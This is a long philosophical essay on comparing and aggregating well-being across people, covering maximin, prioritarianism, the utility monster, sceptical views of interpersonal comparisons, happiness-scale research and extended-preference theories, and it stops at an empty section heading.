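Maximin gives weight only to the worst off. It ranks an outcome in which both people have 1.1 above the unequal one, so Ada must lose 7.9 for Ben to gain 0.1. Under maximin, Voorhoeve's manager would also have to save one life rather than prevent any number of cases of paraplegia, if death leaves a person worst off.

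We also have to decide over what period to judge who is worst off. Parfit imagines many people who were in agony yesterday, and one man, Z, who had only minor pain. Today we can spare Z a day of agony or spare each of the others a day of minor pain. If we consider only today, maximin favours helping Z. If we count both days, someone will have had a day of agony and a day of minor pain whatever we do. Maximin then ranks the options equally, and leximin favours helping the others, because that leaves only one person in the worst position. Parfit thinks past suffering counts, so we should compare whole lives.

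Prioritarians give some weight to everyone, but they accept less total well-being. In the move to the more equal outcome, Ada loses 5 and Ben gains only 4. How much well-being prioritarians will give up depends on the shape of g, which the idea of priority doesn't determine. If we raise each utility to the power 0.8 instead of taking its square root, the unequal outcome scores higher, at 6.80 to 6.66. The rule also needs a fixed zero and can go against what everyone wants when outcomes are uncertain, as discussed earlier.

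Giving priority to the worse off explains some judgements that contractualists try to explain by comparing people one at a time. In another pair of Parfit's cases, Blue faces 100 days of pain. If the others face only 10 days each, many people would relieve Blue's pain rather than the others'. If everyone faces 100 days, it seems better to spare each person 10 days than to spare Blue all of hers. Her possible gain is the same in both cases, but she is worse off than the others only in the first. Scanlon is now inclined to agree that a person's reasons for wanting help can be stronger when she is worse off.

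In *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, Brink (1993) argues that adding utilities with priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons. But such priority doesn't protect Jones, because enough viewers can always make up for a smaller weight on each viewer's gain. Suppose one person falls from 1 to 0 so that others can rise from 100 to 101. Two such gains outweigh the loss if we add utilities, and twenty-one outweigh it if we add their square roots.

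### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose we have 1,010 units of food to share between a monster and ten people. Each person gets one point of utility per unit, and the monster gets a thousand points per unit.

| Rule | Food for each person | Food for the monster |
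|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1,010 |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | 1,000 |
| Maximin | About 101 | About 0.1 |

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit replied that we can't really imagine such a creature. Its life would have to be worth more than the lives of everyone it deprived, perhaps millions of times more than any human life, and we have no idea what that would be like, so our reaction to the example is poor evidence. But the monster doesn't have to be so extreme. If it got only two points from each unit, however many it already had, maximizing the sum would still mean giving it everything. That creature is much easier to imagine, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could one day gain far more from resources than we do.

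Utilitarians can also say that Nozick's utility monster should get the food. We would feed a hungry child before a mouse if we thought the child had more to gain, and we don't call the child a monster. Losing a unit of food would be a thousand times worse for the monster than for any of us, so our reluctance to give it the food may be self-interest. This argument deserves more weight than it usually gets. But a person could admire someone who gave up her food for the monster and still deny that anyone may take it from her.

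Giving priority to the worse off reduces the problem without removing it. If we add the square roots of people's well-being, the monster still takes 99 per cent of the food. If we add logarithms instead, everyone gets an equal share of about 92 units, however efficiently the monster turns food into well-being. But if the monster's well-being doubled with each extra unit, it would again take nearly all the food, leaving everyone else with about 1.4 units each.

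Maximin protects people from the monster, but it can give most of the food to the person who gains least from it. If we replace the monster with a man who gets only a thousandth of a point from each unit of food, maximin gives him 1,000 units and leaves one for each of the other ten people, so that all eleven have one point. Maximizing the sum would give him nothing.

Nozick's own solution was to limit what anyone may do to people, regardless of total utility. Liberty Fund explains that such a limit holds even when breaking it would prevent more violations elsewhere. The ten people could then keep their food if they had a right to it, and we could still add utilities when choosing among acts that violate nobody's rights. We would need a separate argument for what those rights are. Liberty Fund also allows exceptions for extreme scarcity and for catastrophes such as the end of the world, so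 the total matters again once enough people stand to lose.

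## Whether comparisons between persons can be true or false

In Nozick's example, the monster gains a thousand points from each unit of food and a person gains one. Many economists would reply that nobody could know this, or that there is no fact to know. They have meant several different things by this, and an answer to one of these claims may not answer the others.

### Four sceptical claims

The English economist William Stanley Jevons thought that nobody could verify a comparison between persons. In a passage that List quotes, he wrote that one mind's susceptibility might be "a thousand times greater than that of another". If Ben felt every pleasure and pain a thousand times as strongly as Ada, his motives would keep the same proportions to one another, so he would make the same choices he makes now. Robbins similarly concluded in 1932 that, because people can't look into each other's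 minds, there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people".

In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), a comment on Harrod, Robbins tells of an official who explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim but could not see how to refute it by observation. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is closer to a value judgement than to a statement of fact. He was happy to make that judgement himself, and called the practical implications of his dispute with Harrod "very slender".

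Arrow went further in 1951 and wrote that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning".

A sceptic might also say that there is no fact about how two people's utilities compare. None of these three economists quite claimed this. Jevons's remark suggests the opposite, since a difference we could never discover is still a difference, although he added that no "common denominator of feeling" seemed possible. The claim follows more directly from the theory that a person's utilities only summarise that person's choices. If that is true of Ada and Ben, nothing about either of them makes any common scale the right one.

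A claim can be true or false even if we can't verify it. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, but either he did or he didn't.

Robbins's claim that comparisons between persons are value judgements looks weak if we imagine a torturer who can hurt only one of two prisoners. He may want to know which would suffer more, and a kind person may want to know the same thing for the opposite reason. They can agree about the comparison while disagreeing completely about what to do. Robbins's claim is stronger when applied to the evidence people use to make comparisons. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, imagines a woman choosing between two buyers for her house who have similar incomes. She sells to the one who offers more, and says that he wants it more. Davidson replies that if she uses this comparison to justify the sale, she has already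 decided that a higher offer is a reason to favour someone.

Arrow's claim is hard to reconcile with Jevons's. If "Ben feels things a thousand times as strongly as Ada" meant nothing, we couldn't worry that it might be true. Arrow could reply that we only seem to understand the sentence, but he would then have to say the same about everyday comparisons. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), for example, opens with a man who has a spare ticket for a Mozart concert and wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most.

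### Harsanyi on other minds

The man with the ticket can answer by relying on Harsanyi's similarity postulate, and assuming that his friends would react much as he does if they shared his tastes and background. Harsanyi writes this as

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ),

where Aᵢ stands for the resources person i has in situation A, and Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that i's genes, upbringing and experience have produced. V represents the psychological laws that turn these into utility, and it is the same for everyone. Harsanyi admits that we know V badly and will often misjudge people from other cultures. But a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless.

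Harsanyi defends the postulate by appealing to what we already believe about other minds. Ada can't observe that Ben has feelings. She infers it because he has a body like hers and behaves as she does, and when he burns his hand she doesn't doubt that it hurts. Harsanyi thinks the same reasoning entitles her to assume that it hurts him about as much as it would hurt her. If two people match in everything we can observe, supposing a hidden difference between them is, in his words, "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". On this view, anyone who accepts that other people have minds should also accept comparisons between people.

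Two people's utilities can be similar in kind and still differ in amount. Davidson uses an example of Harsanyi's, in which one worker accepts lower wages than another because he is stronger and finds the work less unpleasant. We need to suppose that both men dislike labour to explain why both ask for pay. But if we multiply either man's utilities by ten, he will accept the same wages as before, so the size of his dislike relative to the other man's explains nothing further. Davidson concludes that a scientist has no reason to suppose anything about this relative size, and that she doesn't suppose a hidden difference by leaving it out.

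Davidson's reply is convincing when choices are the only evidence, but less so for the burnt hand, because we also know about nerves, screams and sweating, and these can vary in degree.

Harsanyi's approach has another difficulty when people aren't alike. Suppose Ben trained as a musician and Ada didn't. To compare their enjoyment of Mozart, we would need to know how much training adds to it. Learning that would require comparing trained listeners with untrained ones, which is the comparison V was supposed to provide. People who took up music late can help, because they remember what concerts were like before, but they can speak only for themselves. Harsanyi himself could not tell whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art enjoyed it enormously or were deceiving themselves. He thought few moral or political decisions depend on cases like that.

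### Comparing in order to understand

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* describes a standard picture in which we find out each person's preferences, then compare their utilities, then make a judgement. Davidson thinks we have already begun comparing when we find out what someone prefers.

Davidson starts with beliefs. If Ada takes Ben to believe something about a disease, she has to assume that he is right about much of what a disease is. Otherwise she has no reason to think that his belief is about diseases. Likewise, if Ben seemed to want hunger, cold and broken bones, she would suspect that she had misunderstood his words. So she starts by assuming that what makes her want something will usually make him want it too, and she makes exceptions where she can explain them. By the time she knows what Ben wants, she has already compared his desires with her own. She doesn't choose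 the values she uses for this, so Davidson denies that relying on them is a value judgement.

Davidson's account explains why we compare people so easily, but it is less clear that it determines how much more one person wants something than another does. Davidson concedes that we could rescale Ben's utilities and still explain his behaviour equally well. If Ben wants everything that Ada wants, but twice as much, they still agree about what is worth wanting. Davidson could answer that doubling Ben's utilities is a worse interpretation because it makes him less like Ada for no reason.

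But making people as alike as possible can give the wrong result. J. R. G. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, finds this problem in a theory related to Davidson's. In his example, Bob dislikes almost everything and his double likes almost everything, but they rank their options the same way.

| | Running | Walking | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Bob's double | 8 | 7 | 6 |

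The numbers for Bob's double are always ten higher than Bob's, so the two men make the same choices, even between gambles. Both go running, Bob because it is the option he hates least and his double because it is the one he loves most. An observer who studied only their choices would have no reason to call either man better off. Williams concludes that how strongly people want things must depend partly on how those things feel to them.

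The example also counts against the claim that there are no facts to compare. A sceptic who thinks that utility only summarises choices has to deny that Bob is any worse off than his double, which is much harder to believe than the claim that we can't measure how much worse off he is. Preference theorists may hesitate to accept Williams's solution, though, because it makes comparisons depend on feelings, as hedonism does.

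### How a convention can settle what evidence leaves open

List accepts that even far better evidence than anyone will ever have couldn't settle comparisons between people, but he denies that this makes such comparisons impossible.

His argument depends on the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Evidence underdetermines a theory if it is consistent with both the theory and a rival that contradicts it. A question is indeterminate if neither the evidence nor any independent fact settles it. The number of Caesar's hairs is underdetermined, since no surviving evidence fixes it, but it isn't indeterminate, because he had a definite number of them. Jevons's argument shows only that people's choices underdetermine comparisons between them. Calling these comparisons indeterminate requires the further claim that no independent fact would settle them.

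List compares the problem with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" also fits everything the linguist observes, if she adjusts how she translates other sentences. Quine thought that no fact made one translation correct. Yet people still translate, because they share conventions that favour the simpler scheme. When another English speaker says "rabbit", we take her to mean what we mean. So even if no fact determines how one person's utility compares with another's, a convention could still give such comparisons definite answers.

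One such convention links utility to something observable. Suppose that Ada and Ben both smile more widely the better things go for them. If we assume that equally wide smiles mean equal utility, we can't multiply Ben's utility numbers by ten and leave Ada's unchanged. Doing so would imply that Ben needs ten times as much utility as Ada to produce the same smile. No observation could refute that claim, so the evidence alone doesn't settle whether equal smiles mean equal utility. List describes three attitudes to this assumption. Realists think it is true. Pragmatists, among whom List counts Harsanyi, adopt it because good scientific method avoids assuming differences that nothing supports. Sceptics see no reason to adopt any such assumption.

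List's other suggestion is to treat destitution as equally bad for everyone and plenty as equally good, and to score them 0 and 1. If Ben is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of plenty and a 30 per cent chance of destitution, his life scores 0.7. If Ada is indifferent when the chance of plenty is 60 per cent, her life scores 0.6, so Ben is better off. List acknowledges that using the same endpoints for everyone is a normative assumption.

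Conventions matter more here than in translation. An odd theory about the word "rabbit" harms nobody, but the decision to treat destitution as equally bad for everyone affects who gets help. The Brahmin had a different convention, and if someone asks why we should prefer equal scores to his, we will probably give a moral answer, as Robbins expected. The link to observable signs is easier to defend without ethics. Assuming that Ben's face works like Ada's is much like assuming that his liver works like hers, and we would drop the assumption about his face if we learned that a stroke had paralysed his cheek.

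### Clear cases and close ones

Comparisons may also be vague, in the way that "bald" is vague. A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair isn't, but for some men in between, there may be no fact either way. Similarly, it may be true that a woman whose leg is trapped under a car is suffering more than a man with a hangnail, even if there is no fact about which of two people has the worse headache.

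Sen showed in 1970 how to reason with rough comparisons. We can allow a range of multipliers for Ben's unit and accept a ranking only if it holds for every multiplier in the range. With a multiplier of k, the sums for Ada and Ben's original options are 10 for A, 4 + 3k for B and 4k for C.

| Multipliers we allow for Ben | What is settled | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | A first, B second, C last | Nothing |
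| 1 to 3 | B above C | Where A belongs |
| Any positive number | Nothing | Everything |

In the top row, we get a complete ranking even though we can't tell whether a point for Ben is worth half a point for Ada or one and a half. The bottom row is the position of someone who rejects comparisons altogether. Sen pointed out that this position is extreme, because anyone who holds it can't rule out that total welfare went up when Rome burned, given that Nero enjoyed playing his fiddle.

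There is no good reason why the range should stop at 3 and not at 3.1. But nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a man bald either, and we don't conclude that baldness is an illusion. The practical problem is more serious, because a government may have to choose between A and B when the comparison doesn't rank them. It then needs some other reason for its choice, and shouldn't claim to have based the choice on utilities.

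### What happiness surveys show

If people could report their own utility on a common scale, we could answer Jevons by asking them. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out two conditions for such a scale. Each one-point step on a person's scale must represent an equal change in feeling, and each point must mean the same for different people and at different times.

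Many surveys ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, instead of asking for a number, and researchers then compare group averages. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such answers hardly ever support these comparisons. For example, researchers might compare a town where everyone says "pretty happy" with one where 60 per cent say "very happy" and 40 per cent say "not too happy".

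| Scores for not too, pretty and very happy | Average in the first town | Average in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.8 |

Both sets of scores respect the order of the answers, but a different town comes out happier under each. People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. Without further assumptions, we can be sure that group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle answer. Bond and Lang found no real data that met these conditions.

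Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. But unless the two curves are equally wide, some way of stretching the scale will reverse the order of the averages. In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) reversed nine well-known findings this way, including the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. On the bell-curve assumption, average happiness fell slightly as income per person rose, but its spread also narrowed. If differences among unhappy people are given enough weight, average happiness rose with income. Where the surveys offered at least four answers, Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, given their assumptions about the shape of the curves, and rejected this every time.

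These results support a modest version of the claim that comparisons can't be verified, namely that answers of this kind can't verify them on their own. They don't support the claim that there is nothing to compare, because saying that two groups report their happiness differently assumes that they have some happiness to report.

How much stretching is realistic also matters. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that the reversals occur only if people use the scale very unevenly, and that people probably use it fairly evenly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable (2025)* reports new experiments that found only mild unevenness, and recalculates more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Mild unevenness rarely changed whether something appeared to make people more or less satisfied, but it made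 the relative sizes of the effects unreliable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add utilities, because a government deciding how many people's pay rises make up for one person losing his job needs to know relative sizes.

People's numerical ratings of their feelings seem to measure something real. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Germany, Britain and Australia to check whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital by the next. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts about people's income, family, education and work. For job changes in Britain, the model with the score accounted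 for 4.4 per cent of the variation, compared with 2 per cent for the model with the other facts. Each one-point drop in satisfaction also raised the chance of leaving by roughly the same amount.

This is good evidence that the numbers aren't just noise, but it does less to answer Jevons. The main analysis compares each person with his own average over the years, so its result would be the same if Ben's 6 meant what Ada means by 8. And whether Ben leaves his job depends on how it compares with his other options. If he felt everything a thousand times as strongly, the other options would attract him more strongly too, and he would still leave at the same moment.

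In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested whether people use the scale differently. They asked 3,358 workers on Amazon's online task marketplace to rate their lives from 0 to 100, and also to rate things that were the same for everyone, such as the darkness of a circle. The ratings of these shared items differed mainly because some people gave higher numbers throughout and some spread their numbers over more of the scale.

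Suppose Ada rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80, and Ben rates the same circles at 40, 55 and 70. Each of his ratings is 30 plus half of hers. If he rates his life as he rates circles, his 70 for life satisfaction corresponds to an 80 from Ada, and a rise of 5 points for him corresponds to a rise of 10 for her.

People who rated the shared items highly also tended to rate their own lives highly, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in how people use scales carries over from one topic to another. After they corrected for this and for random error, differences in well-being between people shrank by more than half. As a check, they applied the same correction to people's ratings of their own height, which then matched their actual heights more closely. The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and similar characteristics,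 but it did change several results for anxiety. The authors are still revising the paper. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an evaluation of the interim version, quotes one of its two reviewers calling the paper a "major methodological innovation".

Other habits need different corrections. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few prominent points on the scale, a habit more common among those with less education. Ignoring it makes education appear to do little for life satisfaction, or even harm it, and leads researchers to underestimate how much income matters.

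So part of what Jevons thought was hidden is ordinary measurement error, which researchers can estimate and reduce. But they can't use the circles to learn how strongly Ben feels. The ends of the slider in Benjamin and colleagues' survey stand for the lowest and highest levels possible, and even if Ben's feelings were a thousand times as strong as Ada's, he might fit them between the same two ends.

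Brain scans would not avoid this problem. As Kaiser and Oswald point out, researchers looking for happiness in the brain or the blood must first assume that people's reports of it mean something. If they then find a pattern of activity that goes with high reports, and see that pattern in both Ada and Ben, they must still assume that it feels equally good to both, as List's realists and pragmatists are willing to do.

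## Comparing lives by asking who one would rather be

Assuming that people with similar faces and brains have similar feelings doesn't help a preference theorist. The theorist has only Ada's ranking and Ben's, and neither places Ada in B above or below Ben in B.

Harsanyi's solution was to enlarge the list of things that people rank. Greaves and Lederman explain it with Makena and Laurence, who are choosing dinner. Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena can also compare eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his. If she would rather be one than the other, she has an extended preference, the kind that Harsanyi's impartial observer needed to put two lives on one scale.

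One person's extended preferences are enough to compare people. Suppose Makena ranks all four combinations, and gambles over them, in a way that gives these von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities:

| | Eating meat | Eating fish |
|---|---|---|
| Being Makena | 1 | 0 |
| Being Laurence | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The 0.7 means she is indifferent between being Laurence with fish and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of being Makena with meat and a 30 per cent chance of being Makena with fish. The table contains level comparisons, since Makena with meat ranks above Laurence with fish. If we accept that gaps on such a scale measure amounts of well-being, it also contains unit comparisons, since getting the right dish is worth 1 to Makena and 0.2 to Laurence. We can change the zero and the unit only for all four numbers at once, so we cannot multiply Laurence's numbers by ten without doing the same to Makena's.

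### What it means to prefer being someone else

Makena knows she can't be Laurence. If she preferred a world in which Makena is Laurence and eats fish, she would be ranking something that makes no sense to her.

Greaves and Lederman answer by pointing to a similar puzzle about beliefs. The philosopher John Perry noticed that somebody in a supermarket was spilling sugar, and only later realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had learned which of the shoppers he was. David Lewis described a madman called Heimson who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume, but his delusion is to ascribe to himself the property of being Hume.

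Preferences can also be about which properties one has. Makena prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. Greaves and Lederman represent each option as a pair (w, i), where w is a complete description of a world and i is the person one is in it. An ordinary preference is the special case in which i stays the same, as when Makena compares eating meat with eating fish as herself.

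Makena can have preferences about being Laurence without forgetting who she is. She can have them even though she knows that she will never be Laurence, just as a sick man can prefer to be well even if he knows that no treatment will cure him.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, is less satisfied with this answer. Adler imagines asking Sue Dean, born in 1980, whether she would rather be Cleopatra or Shakespeare. Sue can think of "I am Cleopatra" only as a fiction, and people often want things from fiction that they don't want from life. She may prefer the story of an addict who is killed at fifty, just after resolving to quit, to the story of a contented accountant who dies at eighty. Greaves and Lederman count only self-interested preferences, which would exclude a taste for drama and so deal with the addict example. But this assumes that Sue can tell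 which of her reasons are self-interested when she imagines being Cleopatra.

### Would everyone give the same answer?

Makena's table would settle how she and Laurence compare if everyone else shared her extended preferences. Harsanyi thought that rational and well-informed people would all have the same extended preferences, a claim that Greaves and Lederman call the principle of full coincidence. He asked people making such comparisons to set aside their own attitudes as far as they could, like a historian with strong political views trying to write fairly about the past. In 1992 Harsanyi conceded that people who did this might still reach "somewhat different conclusions", but he expected their conclusions to be close most of the time.

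Harsanyi's argument relies on the causes of people's tastes. Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure than a quiet life and a taste for quiet, while another has the opposite preference. Harsanyi would say that we haven't described the lives fully, because we have left out the genes and upbringing that produced each taste. He thought both people would rank the lives the same way if we added those causes to each description.

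Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that adding a cause of people's preferences to the things they rank doesn't stop it from influencing the ranking. One of Broome's examples is a person who cares about comfort, c, and excitement, e, and who gives comfort more weight with age, t:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Suppose log c is 2 and log e is 1. We can also multiply the whole formula by 100/t without changing how the person ranks comfort and excitement at any given age.

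| | Age 25 | Age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Formula multiplied by 100/t | 5 | 3 |

Both formulas represent the same preferences, so neither can show which age the person would rather be, though the first row might suggest 50 and the second 25. Age only determines how the person ranks other things. Harsanyi's universal formula has the same limitation, because it contains a different ranking for each set of causes and no single ranking that everybody shares.

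Greaves and Lederman retell Broome's main example with an academic, Olga, who values understanding more than earnings, and a banker, Neil, who values earnings more. Even if Olga compares having an academic's life, tastes and the upbringing that produced those tastes with having a banker's, she will choose the academic's, because her own upbringing has left her placing little value on being rich and enjoying it. Neil will choose the banker's for the corresponding reason.

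Mongin finds a different mistake in Harsanyi's argument. Observers who knew all the psychological laws would agree in their predictions of how satisfied anyone would be in any position, but an observer can predict that one man is more satisfied than another without wanting to be him. In Mongin's adaptation of a fable by La Fontaine, the banker would rather be poor and light-hearted, like the shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried, like the banker, though both may know exactly how satisfied each man is. Harsanyi could base his comparisons on those predictions, as his similarity postulate suggests, but he would then be comparing amounts of satisfaction and wouldn't need extended preferences.

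Broome discusses another argument for full coincidence. If Olga took on all of Neil's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would remain. His life would therefore be exactly as good for her, or for anyone else in her place, as it is for Neil. So if people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must all rank the two lives the same way.

Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people's extended preferences match what would be better for them. Neil's life can't be better than Olga's merely because a third person prefers it. If well-being is independent of that preference, we could at most expect rational and well-informed preferences to match it. But the academic and the banker value different goods, and neither seems to be making a mistake. Broome accepts that we can compare many lives, but doubts that an objective scale ranks every pair. Broome (1998), in *Extended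 preferences*, takes the failure of these arguments to refute ordinalism, the view that information about well-being can come only from people's preferences.

### Respecting each person's own ranking

If extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them into one ranking of how well off people are. For a preference theorist, if Neil prefers being a banker to being an academic, the ranking must put Neil as a banker above Neil as an academic. It should also agree with any preference that everyone shares, since the aim is to base well-being on preferences.

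These two requirements can conflict. Greaves and Lederman give an abstract case, which we can illustrate with Olga and Neil. Suppose each prefers their own profession, whoever they are. Suppose they also agree that a banker is better off with Olga's love of learning, and an academic with Neil's worldliness.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga's ranking | Neil as academic | Olga as academic | Olga as banker | Neil as banker |
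| Neil's ranking | Olga as banker | Neil as banker | Neil as academic | Olga as academic |

Both rankings are consistent. If everyone else shares the two views on which Olga and Neil agree, the combined ranking has to meet four conditions:

- Olga as academic ranks above Olga as banker, because Olga prefers it.
- Olga as banker ranks above Neil as banker, because everyone prefers it.
- Neil as banker ranks above Neil as academic, because Neil prefers it.
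- Neil as academic ranks above Olga as academic, because everyone prefers it.

The ranking goes round in a circle, so no consistent ranking meets all four conditions.

Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent this. It requires everyone to adopt each person's own ranking of that person's possible lives:

if (w, i) ≽ᵢ (z, i), then (w, i) ≽ⱼ (z, i),

where ≽ᵢ and ≽ⱼ mean "ranks at least as high as" for persons i and j. Olga could then no longer prefer being Neil the academic to being Neil the banker, because Neil has the opposite preference.

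The principle would be useful to a preference theorist, but this doesn't make it true. Harsanyi defended it as a form of consumer sovereignty, the idea that nobody else may decide what is good for a person. Greaves and Lederman reply that Quinn can respect Petra's right to choose her own dinner and still prefer being Petra eating fish to being Petra eating meat. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued that to rank Petra's options, Quinn has to imagine becoming Petra. But two people can imagine the same life and react to it differently.

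### The trilemma

Greaves and Lederman conclude that a theory based on extended preferences faces three options, and that all of them are bad.

One option is to keep the usual, modest standard for rational and informed preferences, which requires people to have the relevant facts right and not to prefer things in a circle. By that standard, the principle of acceptance is false. Without being misinformed or inconsistent, Olga may think so little of a banker's values that, if she had them, she would want to be unable to live by them. But to avoid the circle while still respecting the preferences that everyone shares, the combined ranking would have to overrule Olga or Neil about their own lives. If it placed Neil as academic above Neil as banker, for example, it would imply that Neil is better off in a career he doesn't want, which preference theorists set out to deny.

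Defenders of the theory can instead set a higher standard for informed people. Someone who knew everything would know which lives were better than others, and it seems irrational to believe that one life is better than another without preferring it. So if one life is at least as good as another, every ideally rational and informed person must rank it at least as high. This implies the principle of acceptance. Neil's preference makes his life as a banker better for him, and Olga knows this, so she must agree.

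The drawback is that a single disagreement now makes two people's lives incomparable. If Olga's life were at least as good as Neil's, nobody could rationally prefer his to hers, and the reverse holds if his life were at least as good. So if rational people disagree about the two lives, neither is better and they aren't equally good. We might accept that about an academic and a banker. But in a country of several million, somebody may sincerely regard education as a curse, and then we could never say that one person was better off than another because she had more of it. The same goes for health, pleasure and wealth. We couldn't even say that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave if one rational person would rather have been the slave. Ignoring eccentrics would rescue most of these comparisons, but if an eccentric has the facts right and consistent preferences, we can't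 exclude him without assuming a view about which lives are good.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, look for rules that can combine conflicting extended preferences without this loss. They find that a theorem related to Arrow's is an obstacle, and recommend giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is a promising way to combine preferences, but it doesn't help a theorist who has chosen the second option, because under that option no rule can rank Olga's life above Neil's while a rational person disagrees.

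The last option is to require ideal preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly, so that an informed person prefers one life to another only if it is better. Everyone's ideal preferences then coincide, as Harsanyi claimed, and the lost comparisons become possible again. But then at least one of Olga and Neil must be irrational, and both must be if neither life is better than the other.

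Greaves and Lederman object that this makes each person's ideal preferences, the ones they would have if they were rational, depend on everyone else's. Robert's ideal preferences could change because Sarah exists, even if he doesn't care about her, because they have to agree with hers. Reaching agreement might also require people to give up their deepest values, and the agreed preferences would then have little to do with what they actually want.

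The explanation is also circular. One life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people count as rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who believe the truths of mathematics. The requirement that everyone agree would be met if everyone adopted Olga's view, or if everyone adopted Neil's. We could choose whichever agreement is closest to people's actual attitudes, but then whether Neil is better off than Olga might depend on how many people share his values.

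Their argument is convincing against anyone who wants extended preferences to explain all comparisons while each person remains the authority on their own life, but it doesn't refute preference theories in general. Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for comparable features within each person's ordinary ranking, or accepting as a basic fact that one person can want something more strongly than another does. We do say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If such facts exist, the strength of a desire could give level comparisons, and the degree to which someone prefers one thing to another could give unit comparisons. Few philosophers have worked this idea out, and the sceptics of the previous section would ask what makes such a claim true.

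### Adler's sympathetic spectators

Adler gives up the question of who one would rather be and asks what people would want for someone they cared about. One reason is that our extended preferences may have nothing to do with well-being. For example, someone who believes strongly in punishment might rather be a criminal in prison than one who escaped punishment, even though he can see that the prisoner is worse off.

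Adler replaces such imaginary swaps with sympathy, which means caring about a person for that person's own sake. Without imagining being Cleopatra, Sue Dean can ask, caring only about Cleopatra, whether she would rather Cleopatra died of a snakebite after her defeat or spent the rest of her life in a Roman prison. Sue's date of birth doesn't prevent her from asking this, and her views on punishment shouldn't affect the answer if she is thinking only of what is good for Cleopatra.

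This method works only for comparing one person's possible lives, because nobody can care exclusively about Cleopatra and exclusively about Shakespeare at the same time. When the lives belong to different people, Adler therefore asks each spectator to judge directly who is better off.

An obvious objection to Adler's account is that it explains well-being by appeal to judgements about well-being. Adler replies that this circularity is harmless, because the account relies on what people think about well-being and not on well-being itself. Similarly, we can say that red things are those that look red to normal observers. Greaves and Lederman think that something may be cool just because people think it is, but that being good must involve more than being thought good. They also object that relying on judgements abandons the original project of deriving comparisons from preferences. That objection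 is fair if Adler's account is meant to rescue a pure preference theory, but someone who never wanted one can ignore it.

Adler doesn't assume that spectators will agree. The simplest way to combine their views is Adler's Pooling Rule, which counts one person as at least as well off as another only if every spectator thinks so. A single dissenter can then make two lives incomparable, as in the second part of the trilemma. Adler suggests that this may be right if facts about well-being just are what idealised spectators agree on, but leaves the search for other rules open.

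Adler also leaves open whether spectators must accept people's views about their own good. Someone who cares about a friend may wish that he drank less and lived longer, even though the friend, thinking only of himself, prefers to keep drinking. Adler finds it plausible that sympathy can be paternalistic, and offers a version with a modified principle of acceptance for readers who disagree.

Even when every spectator agrees, the method so far yields only level comparisons, so it can't support adding utilities. Spectators could judge the sizes of gains directly, or we could infer them from the gambles spectators would choose for someone they cared about. Adler doubts that these two approaches must give the same answer, since a spectator may be as cautious on a friend's behalf as people are about their own well-being.

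## Rules that put everyone's utility on one scale

Extended preferences and sympathetic spectators both require someone to weigh one person's life against another's. We could avoid this by calculating each person's unit of utility from that person's own preferences, using the same formula for everyone. Ada's and Ben's utilities would then have a common unit, and we could add them.

### The zero-one rule

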